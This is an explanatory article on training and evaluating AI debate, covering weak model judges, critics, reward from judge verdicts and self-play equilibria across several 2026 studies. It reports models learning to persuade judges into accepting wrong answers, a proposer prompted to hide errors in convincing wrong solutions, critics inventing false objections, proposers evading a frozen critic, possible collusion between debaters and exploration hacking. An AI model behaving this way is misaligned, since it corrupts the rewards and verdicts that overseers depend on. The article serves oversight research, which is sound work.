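For every debater in the study, checking an answer was easier than producing one. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems themselves, but as critics they classified 76% to 91% of the proposed answers correctly. This advantage could explain why a critic is useful, but it cannot explain why debate failed in two of the pairings, because the debaters there had it too.

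Elasky and colleagues propose a condition with two parts. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection against the problem instead of treating it as testimony to be weighed or summarised. They measured the critic's advantage with macro-F1, but ordinary error rates show the same pattern:

| Debater / judge | Task | Judge's errors from reading the answer alone | Critic's errors | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, consultancy → debate | Gain in macro-F1 from debate |
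|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 22% | 11% | 99% → 98% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 24% | 9% | 88% → 91% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 37% | 22% | 100% → 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 17% | 20% | 82% → 31% | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 25% | 24% | 67% → 53% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

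In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic made more mistakes than the judge did on its own, so agreeing with the critic more often would not make the judge more accurate. The judge also did much less checking after a critic had responded.

One programming problem shows the process working. It asks for a tree with *n* nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if *s* was below *n* or too large. Without a critic, the judge re-ran the examples in the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other node hangs directly from the root. The judge rederived this minimum and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The root's subtree has three nodes and the other two have one each, so the total can't be lower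 than 5, but the program reported building a tree with a total of 3, so the judge changed its verdict.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that, in general, a critic helps by turning a judgment about a whole answer into a smaller claim that the judge can check. The critic didn't have to write a better program, and the judge didn't have to be good at competitive programming.

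The same article describes a failure from the gpt-oss pairing. The proposer's program gave the wrong output for *n* = 0, and the critic named that case. The judge then drew up a table of checks in which the program handled *n* = 0 with a special rule that it did not actually contain, and dismissed the objection with 99% confidence.

A judge can therefore seem to check carefully and still be wrong. Even the larger Qwen judge once rejected a correct program, which both debaters agreed was correct, because of a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented. Critics also made up errors, wrongly objecting to a correct answer in 3% to 11% of the programming debates but in under 2% of the puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that isn't running it, whereas the example grids quickly expose a false rule.

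### How far to trust the condition

The experiment cannot show that both parts of the condition are necessary, because it had only five pairings, and both parts held in three of them and both failed in the other two. The judge also may not need to check anything for its score to rise. If the critic makes half as many mistakes as the judge, the judge would improve just by copying the critic's verdicts. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which is what copying would produce.

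The evidence that these judges were checking and not copying comes from a single model, Claude Opus, which labelled the judges' behaviour in the transcripts. No person tested how reliable its labels were, and some of the transcripts came from Opus models. The fall from 82% to 31% in the gpt-oss pairing is probably too large to be explained by how Opus labels transcripts, but the near-perfect scores are less trustworthy. Checking would matter more in training, because a critic that learned the judge was copying it would no longer need to be right.

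The size of debate's gain over consultancy also depended on how badly the judge did without a critic. The original prompt for the larger Qwen pairing told the judge to distrust the proposer and look for a counterexample, which lowered its score after consultancy. A simpler prompt raised that score from 0.69 to 0.77 and left the debate score almost unchanged, halving the gain to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters. The gain shrank to 3.3 points with the original prompt and was only 1.9 points with the simpler one, too small to distinguish from zero. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, while consultancy scores rose to nearly the same level. This fits the 2024 finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from judging copies of itself. A critic may have little to add when the judge can see everything and is as capable as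 the debaters.

Giving the judge more text from the proposer's side did not replace a critic. Adding a second consultant, who wrote and defended its own program, produced no significant improvement on the larger Qwen pairing and made the judge worse on the smaller one. Two consultants did nearly as well as two debaters in the reading-comprehension experiments of Arnesen and colleagues, but those consultants always defended opposite answers, so the judge had a case against each one. When each consultant defends its own program, both programs may be wrong and no one points out the errors to the judge.

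### One criticism was enough

Only the critic's opening message helped the judge. When Elasky and colleagues removed all the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time, with no significant change in macro-F1. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches moved 104 verdicts towards acceptance and 28 towards rejection, but the judge was no more accurate afterwards.

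Kenton and colleagues also found in 2024 that three rounds were no better than one, and the same was true of the trained debaters in the previous section. So far, judges have benefited from the first criticism but hardly at all from the chain of replies that the original argument for debate relied on. For a developer who only wants an answer labelled right or wrong, a single critique takes less compute and seems to work as well.

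### The tasks had to be easy to mark

Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles because a computer could mark them reliably. In their earlier runs on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, debate had appeared to make the judge much worse at rejecting wrong answers. The judge accepted 90% of the answers marked wrong, against 30% when it saw the answer without a debate. They traced much of this to the benchmark, where an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task called for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day, but its test required a list one day shorter. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge accepted their programs, but the test marked them wrong.

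Mathematics problems marked only on the final answer caused a different difficulty. In pilot debates, the Qwen models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published too recently for the models to have memorised them. If a critic correctly exposes a bad step in such a solution and the judge rejects it, the judge's verdict is marked wrong because the final answer matches the key. Marking only the conclusion would suit philosophical arguments poorly, because the steps are most of what there is to assess.

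Elasky and colleagues say they do not know whether the benefit extends to tasks without an answer key, such as judging a research proposal. They also did no training, so their debaters had never been rewarded for persuading these judges. The Opus judge still accepted 22 of the 47 wrong grids after a debate, down from 33 after consultancy. Training a model on those verdicts would reward nearly half of its wrong answers.

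## Does debate training make the trained model's own answers more accurate?

Better verdicts help a developer only if they lead to a better model. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, in the mathematics experiment used earlier as the example of a training step. They explain in a post about the work that, after training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic, any rebuttal and the judge. The debate is meant to supply an accurate reward, so they measure its success by answer accuracy.

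Earlier experiments, including those by Arnesen and colleagues and the 2024 DeepMind study by Kenton and colleagues, aimed to make the judge more accurate. When the aim is instead to make the trained model's own answers more accurate, a debate may still succeed even if the critic makes a false objection, provided the proposer learns to write solutions that survive such attacks. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true.

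They want a model as judge because one attempt at a long task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to read at the speed training requires. They expect developers to use the current generation of models to score the training of the next, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

### Problems, models and protocols

The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, and each had a known final answer. Kenton and colleagues trained the model on half of the problems and tested it on the other half, the validation set.

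The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker of the two for most of the run.

The experiment compared three protocols, named after the order of turns. In A, the proposer writes a solution and the judge rules on it, which is RLAIF. In AB, a critic responds to the solution before the judge rules. In ABA, the proposer then writes a rebuttal, which earns the same reward as its solution. In every protocol, the judge rules on whether the final answer is correct, not on the quality of the reasoning. A fourth set-up, RLVR, replaces the judge in A with the answer key and serves as the upper bound.

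Each debate trains only one randomly chosen turn, so about half the batch trains solutions in AB and about a third in ABA. The researchers capped the length of critiques and rebuttals because without a cap the critic soon won almost every debate.

### Scoring the judge

Judge accuracy is a poor guide when most answers are right, for the reason that led Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal to use macro-F1. Kenton and colleagues chose a different remedy, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key. Suppose the judge accepts *a* right answers and rejects *b*, and accepts *c* wrong answers and rejects *d*. Then

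MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a judge that is always right scores +1, one that is always wrong scores −1, and one that tosses a coin scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC over plain accuracy because a high score requires the judge to do well on both right and wrong answers. If a judge accepts every answer, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value to assign.

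The invented figures below describe four judges that each rule on the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 6 | 84% | 0.64 |
| Swayed by the proposer | 69 | 24 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Swayed by the critic | 20 | 1 | 49% | 0.28 |
| Accepts everything | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0 |

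The judge that accepts everything has much higher accuracy than the one swayed by the critic, but only the second rewards right answers more often than wrong ones. MCC correctly ranks the second judge higher. It also falls whichever debater sways the judge, and Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in the judge's MCC over training.

MCC can also shift a little when the judge hasn't changed, because it depends on the share of answers that are correct. If the careful judge kept the same error rates while that share rose from 65% to 75%, its MCC would fall from 0.65 to 0.62, a drop too small to confuse with judge hacking.

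### Reward went up and accuracy came down

When the proposer trained alone, its reward on the validation problems kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The proposer was learning to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer* (Nagori, 2026) found a similar problem outside debate. It trained question-answering models on easy-to-compute stand-ins for a model judge's criteria, and their accuracy on biomedical questions averaged 0.21, against 0.51 without that training.

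With a critic, the reward rose less, MCC held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

One of the published transcripts, from about two-thirds of the way through an AB run, shows what the critic could contribute. In the problem, three positive numbers multiply to 1, and their sum *E* and the sum of their reciprocals add up to 8. The task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums, *E*(8 − *E*). This product shrinks as *E* moves away from 4, so the minimum occurs at the possible value of *E* farthest from 4. The proposer treated the three numbers as the roots of a cubic equation, applied a condition to the cubic's derivative, and concluded that *E* could fall to about 3.62, which gives a product of about 15.86.

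The critic objected, in fewer than 100 words, that at this value of *E* the cubic has only one real root, so three such numbers don't exist. The judge could check this, because at *E* ≈ 3.62 the derivative has a repeated root, so the cubic can have three real roots only if all three are equal. Since they multiply to 1, each would have to be 1, and their sum would be 3. The judge correctly ruled against the proposer, as the true minimum is about 15.97.

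The judge had also tried several ways of solving the problem and never found that number. As in the programming debates of Elasky and colleagues, the critic gave the judge a smaller claim to test. But here the verdict also set a reward, which pushed the model away from a plausible but wrong solution.

### What 45% of the gap amounts to

The best accuracy on the validation problems was 72.63% for the proposer alone, 74.74% with a critic and 77.30% with the answer key as the reward. Kenton and colleagues report the improvement as the "performance gap recovered":

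(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between plain RLAIF and training on the answer key. But the whole gap is less than five percentage points, so the model trained with a critic solved about two more problems out of every 100 than the plain RLAIF model.

The measure comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI study that trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. In that study, a score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Kenton and colleagues instead set the zero point at the best accuracy of plain RLAIF. If they had followed Burns and colleagues and used the judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, debate would score about 76% and plain RLAIF about 56%. The choice of zero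 point changes the percentage a great deal but doesn't affect the two-point difference in accuracy.

The 45% figure is also uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single RLVR run. The 95% interval for that run's accuracy extends down to 75.85%. If the true ceiling were that low, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap, but if it were the same distance above the estimate, debate would have recovered only about a third.

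The evidence that the critic helped at all is stronger. Kenton and colleagues trained the lone proposer three times and the debating pair four times, with different limits on the critic's length and one different prompt. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The calculation also pools the runs, so it doesn't account for chance differences between them.

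### Why a plateau may be worth more than a peak

The researchers compared the runs at their peak validation accuracy, which they needed the answer key to find. This makes plain RLAIF look better than it would in practice, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The reward would not help, since it keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall. A developer who stopped plain RLAIF too late would end up with a model well below the 72.63% accuracy reported in the comparison.

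For this reason, Kenton and colleagues consider the stability of the judge and of the accuracy more important than the two-point gain. If accuracy stays level after it climbs, a developer can stop training at almost any later point and lose very little accuracy. They suspect that this stability also produced the higher peak, because the model could keep learning mathematics longer before persuasion raised its reward more than better mathematics did, but they haven't established the mechanism.

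The single-player and two-player runs differed in more than the presence of a critic. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, to a quarter of its single-player value. They also used only half of each batch to train solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate-trained proposer had therefore been optimized much less for the judge's approval. Slower training, rather than the critic, could explain some of the delay in judge hacking. Running the lone proposer at the lower rate for several times as long would separate the two explanations.

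Some evidence suggests that progress had stopped at the plateau rather than just slowed. Kenton and colleagues paired proposers saved at different points in an AB run with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, when validation accuracy also levelled off. Later critics did better against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither side improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear sign of the debaters cycling through strategies, which Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. But a plateau within one run cannot show that accuracy would hold in a much longer one.

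Debate training also takes more steps to reach its peak. The two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights, and giving each role its own weights would double the memory required.

Simpler changes to plain RLAIF did not work. In one, the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, on the theory that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The model learned to hack this judge even faster, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. In another, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. Adding a critic that stayed frozen while the proposer trained was no better than having no critic.

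### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This left it little chance of solving a competition problem by itself, so it had to rely on what the debaters wrote.

With this judge, MCC held up best under ABA, less well under AB and worst under A, and validation accuracy followed the same order. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The benefit of later speeches with this judge contrasts with experiments by Arnesen et al. and Elasky et al., in which speeches after the first added almost nothing. Their judges may have been capable enough to assess the first criticism without hearing a reply.

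In one ABA transcript, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about two numbers *x* and *y* with *x*ʸ = *y*ˣ. The critic named no error but urged the judge to look hard at the derivative of (ln *t*)/*t* and the proposer's conclusion from it. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained how it had used it. The judge accepted the solution in four sentences. Such an objection takes little effort to make, and a judge that cannot do the calculus cannot dismiss it without help.

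The weakened judge with ABA led to almost the same validation accuracy as the standard judge with AB, although the weakened judge's MCC was lower from the start. The two judges deteriorated at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how well it performs. This makes sense if a poor judge's mistakes are mostly random, because right answers still earn more on average and the model still improves, but slowly. A judge whose mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn is more dangerous, even if it makes fewer mistakes at first.

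Part of the better protocols' advantage could again come from weaker pressure on the proposer, though, because they trained its first turn less. Solutions make up the whole training batch under A, about half under AB and about a third under ABA. The debaters also did not become more honest. The researchers say the first solutions were what they had hoped for, but the late critiques and rebuttals were not.

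### Telling the proposer to be wrong

The researchers also tested whether the rewards could overcome bad intentions, which they simulated with a prompt. They told the proposer to solve the problem correctly in its private reasoning, decide where to hide an error, and then write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. The rewards stayed the same.

Early in training, the proposer followed the instruction to give a wrong answer, but not very skilfully. One problem asked for the smallest whole number *n* for which *n* and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, are all different. The proposer tried five cases, found that none of them worked and then answered 1024 anyway, which is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1024 both round down to 2. The judge ruled against it. In other debates, the proposer revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed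 to give a wrong answer".

Later in training, the proposer ignored the instruction and solved the problems as usual. Its accuracy started much lower than in the ordinary runs but reached a similar peak, both with and without a critic. A judge that accepted right answers more often than wrong ones was therefore enough to overcome the instruction, though this took about 20% of the training steps. The critic helped afterwards, when the proposer trained without one began to hack the judge while the proposer trained with one held steady.

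The researchers also paired the weakened judge with a critic prompted to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. The proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate, but the judge's verdicts were worse because the critic kept inventing errors until the end of training, which its reward did not discourage.

Rewards also overrode good instructions. The standard prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" that should confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by late training it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution. A developer who wants honest critics will have to reward honesty, because prompting for it will stop working as training continues.

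Kenton and colleagues describe the test as fairly mild. A model can drop an instruction in a prompt more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training, and they have not tested goals acquired that way.

### Persuasion generalises more easily than mathematics

A model can do well on its training problems by memorising what worked on them, so researchers compare its reward on those problems with its reward on new validation problems. Under RLVR, the training reward was well above the validation reward. The gap was much smaller when a model judge set the reward, with or without a critic.

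An additional experiment suggests a reason for this that is less favourable to model judges. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only 20% of the problems. Under RLVR, the reward on training problems rose faster and the results on new problems got worse, as expected when a model has fewer problems to learn from. With a lone proposer and a model judge, the gap between results on training problems and new problems widened much less.

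Kenton and colleagues infer that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. A technique for counting arrangements is no use in a geometry problem, but a phrase that makes the judge less careful may work in both. On this view, a small gap can mean the model has learned something general about the judge but little about mathematics. A few training problems where the judge is easy to fool could then affect the model's behaviour on all the others. The researchers offer this as an intuitive explanation and say they do not yet understand why the gap differs so much in their main experiment.

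### What the mathematics made possible

The researchers say the most critical question they leave open is whether their results transfer to tasks without an answer key. In mathematics, the judge can check definite claims, such as whether a cubic has three real roots. Where correctness is subjective, they expect the judge will have substantially more trouble telling sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones. The critic's objections might then be no easier to check than the answer itself.

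Mathematics made the judge's task harder in one respect. The judge ruled on the final answer, so a real flaw in the reasoning did not settle whether that answer was correct. The judge might still have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming a single mistake. A judge asked only about the reasoning would not have to do this, but the researchers would have had no answer key for scoring its verdicts.

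The judge and the trained model also came from the same family and had similar training. People who oversee a far more capable system may make different kinds of mistakes from a model judge, though the experiment is closer to practice if developers use each generation of models to judge the next. The protocol works only if both debaters try to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to mislead the judge, so Kenton and colleagues propose starting debate training before a model has any tendency to do this.

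For tasks without an answer key, they suggest training with small models and scoring the results with a more powerful judge that wasn't used in training. This could reveal whether the model had learned tricks that work only on the small judge, but it would miss any that work on both.

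## Must the critic be trained too, or is a fixed critic enough?

In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic was trained alongside the proposer, which slowed training and gave the critic a chance to learn tricks. If an untrained critic worked as well, a developer could write one good prompt for the critic and train only the proposer. That would also weaken the case for self-play, which depends on the two sides having to improve together.

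Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a critic helped, but making it better at winning added almost nothing. Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic didn't help at all, and concluded that training both sides together is essential.

### A game tree in place of a training run

Arcadia applied best-of-N to both sides of the debate at once, without any training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and then 50 critiques of each solution. A judge model read each solution-critique pair and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The pair's score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no". The 2,500 scores for each question form a tree that branches first by solution and then by critique.

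In the ideal version of this game, the critic answers each solution *a* with the critique *c* that most lowers the judge's score *J*(*a*, *c*). The proposer, expecting this, picks the solution that holds up best:

max over *a* of [min over *c* of *J*(*a*, *c*)].

The calculation first takes the minimum over critiques, then the maximum over solutions. Best-of-N softens both steps. With best-of-*m* critiques, the most damaging ones get more weight as *m* rises. At *m* = 1, the critic is unoptimised and all its critiques count equally. Best-of-*n* works the same way for solutions. The researchers can set *m* and *n* separately, so they can strengthen one side without changing the other.

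In the invented example below, solution A is right, solution B is wrong, and each has two critiques.

| | Score with no critic | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Unoptimised critic (average) | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (right) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| Solution B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.375 |

The best-of-2 critic draws twice with replacement, so it has a three-in-four chance of selecting the more damaging critique, and B's expected score is ¾ × 0.20 + ¼ × 0.90 = 0.375. Without a critic, the judge scores the wrong solution higher, and a best-of-2 proposer submits the right one 25% of the time. With either critic, the judge scores the right solution higher, and the proposer submits it 75% of the time. The best-of-2 critic widens the gap between the scores but does not change accuracy, because best-of-*n* depends only on which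 solution ranks higher.

Optimising the critic helps when the average score ranks the solutions in the wrong order. Suppose critique 2 of solution B were less damaging and left a score of 0.50. B's average would then be 0.70, above A's 0.65, but the best-of-2 critic would lower B to 0.60, just below A's 0.625. The same selection does harm if the most damaging critique of a correct solution is a false objection that fools the judge.

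### Adding a critic helped, but optimising it did not

The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its private reasoning switched off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F-Lean, which the model had to prove in Lean, a language where a computer checks every step. Sonnet had solved each question in between 5% and 60% of its attempts, which left room to improve. The sample was small because a full tree with rebuttals took over 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question.

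Optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer won more often but its accuracy fell, so ten or twenty samples were enough to produce judge hacking without any training.

Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean, lowering the proposer's win rate and raising its accuracy. Replacing that critic with a best-of-10 critic barely changed accuracy on all three tasks. The pattern held with other debaters and judges and on 30 questions chosen more randomly.

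A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on Lean it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate. The proposer was instructed not to concede, and the judge could not run Lean, so confident defences of broken proofs may well have persuaded the judge. Arcadia also gave a lone proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the debate would have used. This raised accuracy more than debate did on Lean, but less on the other two tasks.

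The null result for optimising the critic doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the estimate depends on fewer critiques as *m* rises and so becomes noisier. On LiveCodeBench with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was strongly optimised, but the difference was within the margin of error. Arcadia says the results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

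### A counterexample with the wrong number in it

The average also hides differences between questions. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions. On these, some critiques gave a specific input that broke the program. That is the easiest way to convince the judge, so selection favoured those critiques.

One of the five concerns a random walk on a tree with *N* arms, each *M* nodes long. The task is to find the average number of steps a walker starting at the centre takes to visit every node. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gives the right answer, 20, for the example in the problem. Two critiques in Arcadia Alignment's transcripts test the formula on two arms of one node each, where it gives 6. The weaker critique calculates that the true answer is also 6 and moves on, and the judge gives the solution a score of 0.59. The stronger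 critique calculates 4 and says the formula is wrong, and the judge gives the solution a score of zero.

Arcadia presents the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in a single step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails on this input, but the critic's own calculation was also wrong. Selecting for the judge's verdict rewarded the right conclusion without requiring a correct argument for it.

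On another question, optimising the critic made the results worse. Even the strongest critique contained no input that broke the program, so selection could only favour the unsupported objections that were most persuasive to the judge.

### Frozen critics in actual training

Kenton and colleagues report in a single sentence that, in preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the proposer did about as well as plain RLAIF or worse. They give no figures and do not name the critic model. This is weak evidence that joint training is essential.

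*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller comparison, using a related method. It trains a model, the proposer, against a critic that names one specific way the proposer's output might fail, such as a test case a program might not pass or a doubtful fact in a biography. An outside checker then tests that point. The critic earns the reward if the failure is real, and the proposer earns it otherwise. With no judge to persuade, the critic cannot win with rhetoric, so the experiment isolates whether a proposer learns to evade a critic that never changes.

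In programming, the proposer did learn to get past the frozen critic. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic's tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the proposer avoided them by writing simpler programs instead of fixing its bugs. Training the critic had a much smaller effect on the final model. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the model solved 91.5% before training, 92.1% after training with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, which is about two more problems than with the frozen critic.

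The biography results are harder to interpret. Before training, 62% of the facts in the model's biographies were correct. This rose to 82.5% with the frozen critic and 81.7% with the trained critic. But the model trained against the frozen critic also wrote less, averaging 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic. Wu and colleagues treat this as evasion, but it could also be sensible caution, since those biographies contained fewer errors too. Unlike in the mathematics runs, a frozen critic was far better than none. This may be because the outside checker discards false objections that would mislead a judge.

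### Finding the error is easier than convincing the judge

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main mathematics runs, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether the model was capable of more. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the answer key to set its reward, which debate training does not do.

In one version, the critic labelled the solution right or wrong and earned a reward if its label matched the answer key. It learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other version, it earned a reward only if the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones. Its reward rose only slowly in this version. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to give a clear training signal, or that its initial verdict may be too hard to change.

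The two rewards measure different things, so the learning curves are not directly comparable. Still, the model could apparently recognise a wrong solution well before it could persuade the judge that it was wrong. If so, a frozen critic may already know enough mathematics, and much of what training can add is skill at persuading the judge. Ordinary debate training rewards the critic only for persuading the judge to reject the solution. Without an answer key, a developer couldn't reward it for leading the judge to the truth.

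### What could reconcile the two results

One possible explanation is the amount of optimisation. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a single fixed source of reward. In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Choosing the best of 20 solutions is mild optimisation compared with a long training run. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that an optimised critic might matter only once the proposer has begun to exploit the fixed one. Some of its accuracy curves were starting to turn downward.

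On this account, the two experiments covered earlier and later stages of the same process. If so, the frozen critic in the mathematics runs should have beaten plain RLAIF at first, until the proposer learned to get around it, but Kenton and colleagues mention no such period.

Training also lets a proposer apply what it learned on one question to the next, which best-of-N cannot do. If a frozen critic never checks whether a formula applies at the edges of its range, a proposer trained on thousands of problems can learn to put its gaps there. This kind of learning would produce a decline like the frozen critic's in the *RLAC* programming runs.

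Hidden reasoning explains only half of the conflict. Arcadia's critics had to start writing at once, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them. Choosing among ten such critiques may add little because few are good. The mathematics debaters could reason privately for as long as they liked before writing a short critique. This should have made a frozen critic more useful, but apparently it didn't.

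The number of critiques per solution may matter as much. The "unoptimised critic" in Arcadia's calculation is an average over 50 critiques of each solution, which reduces the noise from any single critique. In a follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment post, which separates the effect of averaging from that of selecting damaging critiques, averaging has a large effect and selection has almost none, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. In the mathematics training, each sampled solution received only one critique. The noise would partly cancel over many updates, but it would still slow learning.

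The critics' instructions also differed. Arcadia told its critic never to concede. The standard prompt in the mathematics experiment asked the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the trained critic gradually stopped following it. A frozen critic with that prompt would have kept conceding, even when it had missed an error, and each mistaken concession would have encouraged the judge to accept a wrong answer. If the preliminary runs used this prompt, they tested the effect of the instruction to confirm correct solutions as much as the effect of freezing the critic.

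A direct test would train the same proposer with no critic, with a frozen critic that always objects, and with a critic trained alongside it. All three runs would use the same learning rate and the same number of updates on solutions, which the main mathematics runs did not.

### An equilibrium that training may not find

The theoretical case for self-play is that honest debaters win at equilibrium. A proof of this shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but training still has to find it through many small changes to a model's weights. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that no theory guarantees self-play will work in every game, and that training could be unsafe along the way even if its end point were safe.

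Later proposals state the gap more precisely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves its guarantees for training methods that converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other makes its best reply. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that convergence needs its own evidence. Diminishing returns may show that training has settled, but this could be at a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer help either side and a better strategy lies further away. The sketch leaves open whether ordinary gradient training can reach the intended equilibrium in a realistic time. The main reason it gives for concern about reaching the wrong equilibrium is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying behaviour that training would reinforce.

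*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a small example of how learning can fail even though a winning honest strategy exists. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is decisive, so the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic replies. With the other, the judge gives whichever answer the critic's reply supports. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

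The proposer has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument. If the critic always agrees, the proposer then wins every round and stays wrong forever. If the critic always disagrees, the proposer loses with every combination except the right answer and the decisive argument, which it finds after an average of 1.5 losses.

The usual objective doesn't rule out the agreeable critic. Against a proposer that always makes the decisive argument, every critic loses every round, so agreeing has the same worst case as objecting. The paper therefore proposes to train the critic on its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. In this example, a fixed critic is enough if it always objects. But in a real debate, the critic also has to find an objection that works, which may become harder as the proposer improves.

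### A training run that hardly moved

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models in prover-estimator debate, the protocol behind the 2025 guarantees. A prover claims that an answer to a QuALITY reading question is correct and breaks that claim into subclaims. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it judges least accurate, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a stronger model to check.

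Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. The estimator trained in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim, 0 for a false one). The prover trained by reinforcement learning in every fifth iteration, so it had only about 20 rounds of training in a run of 100 iterations.

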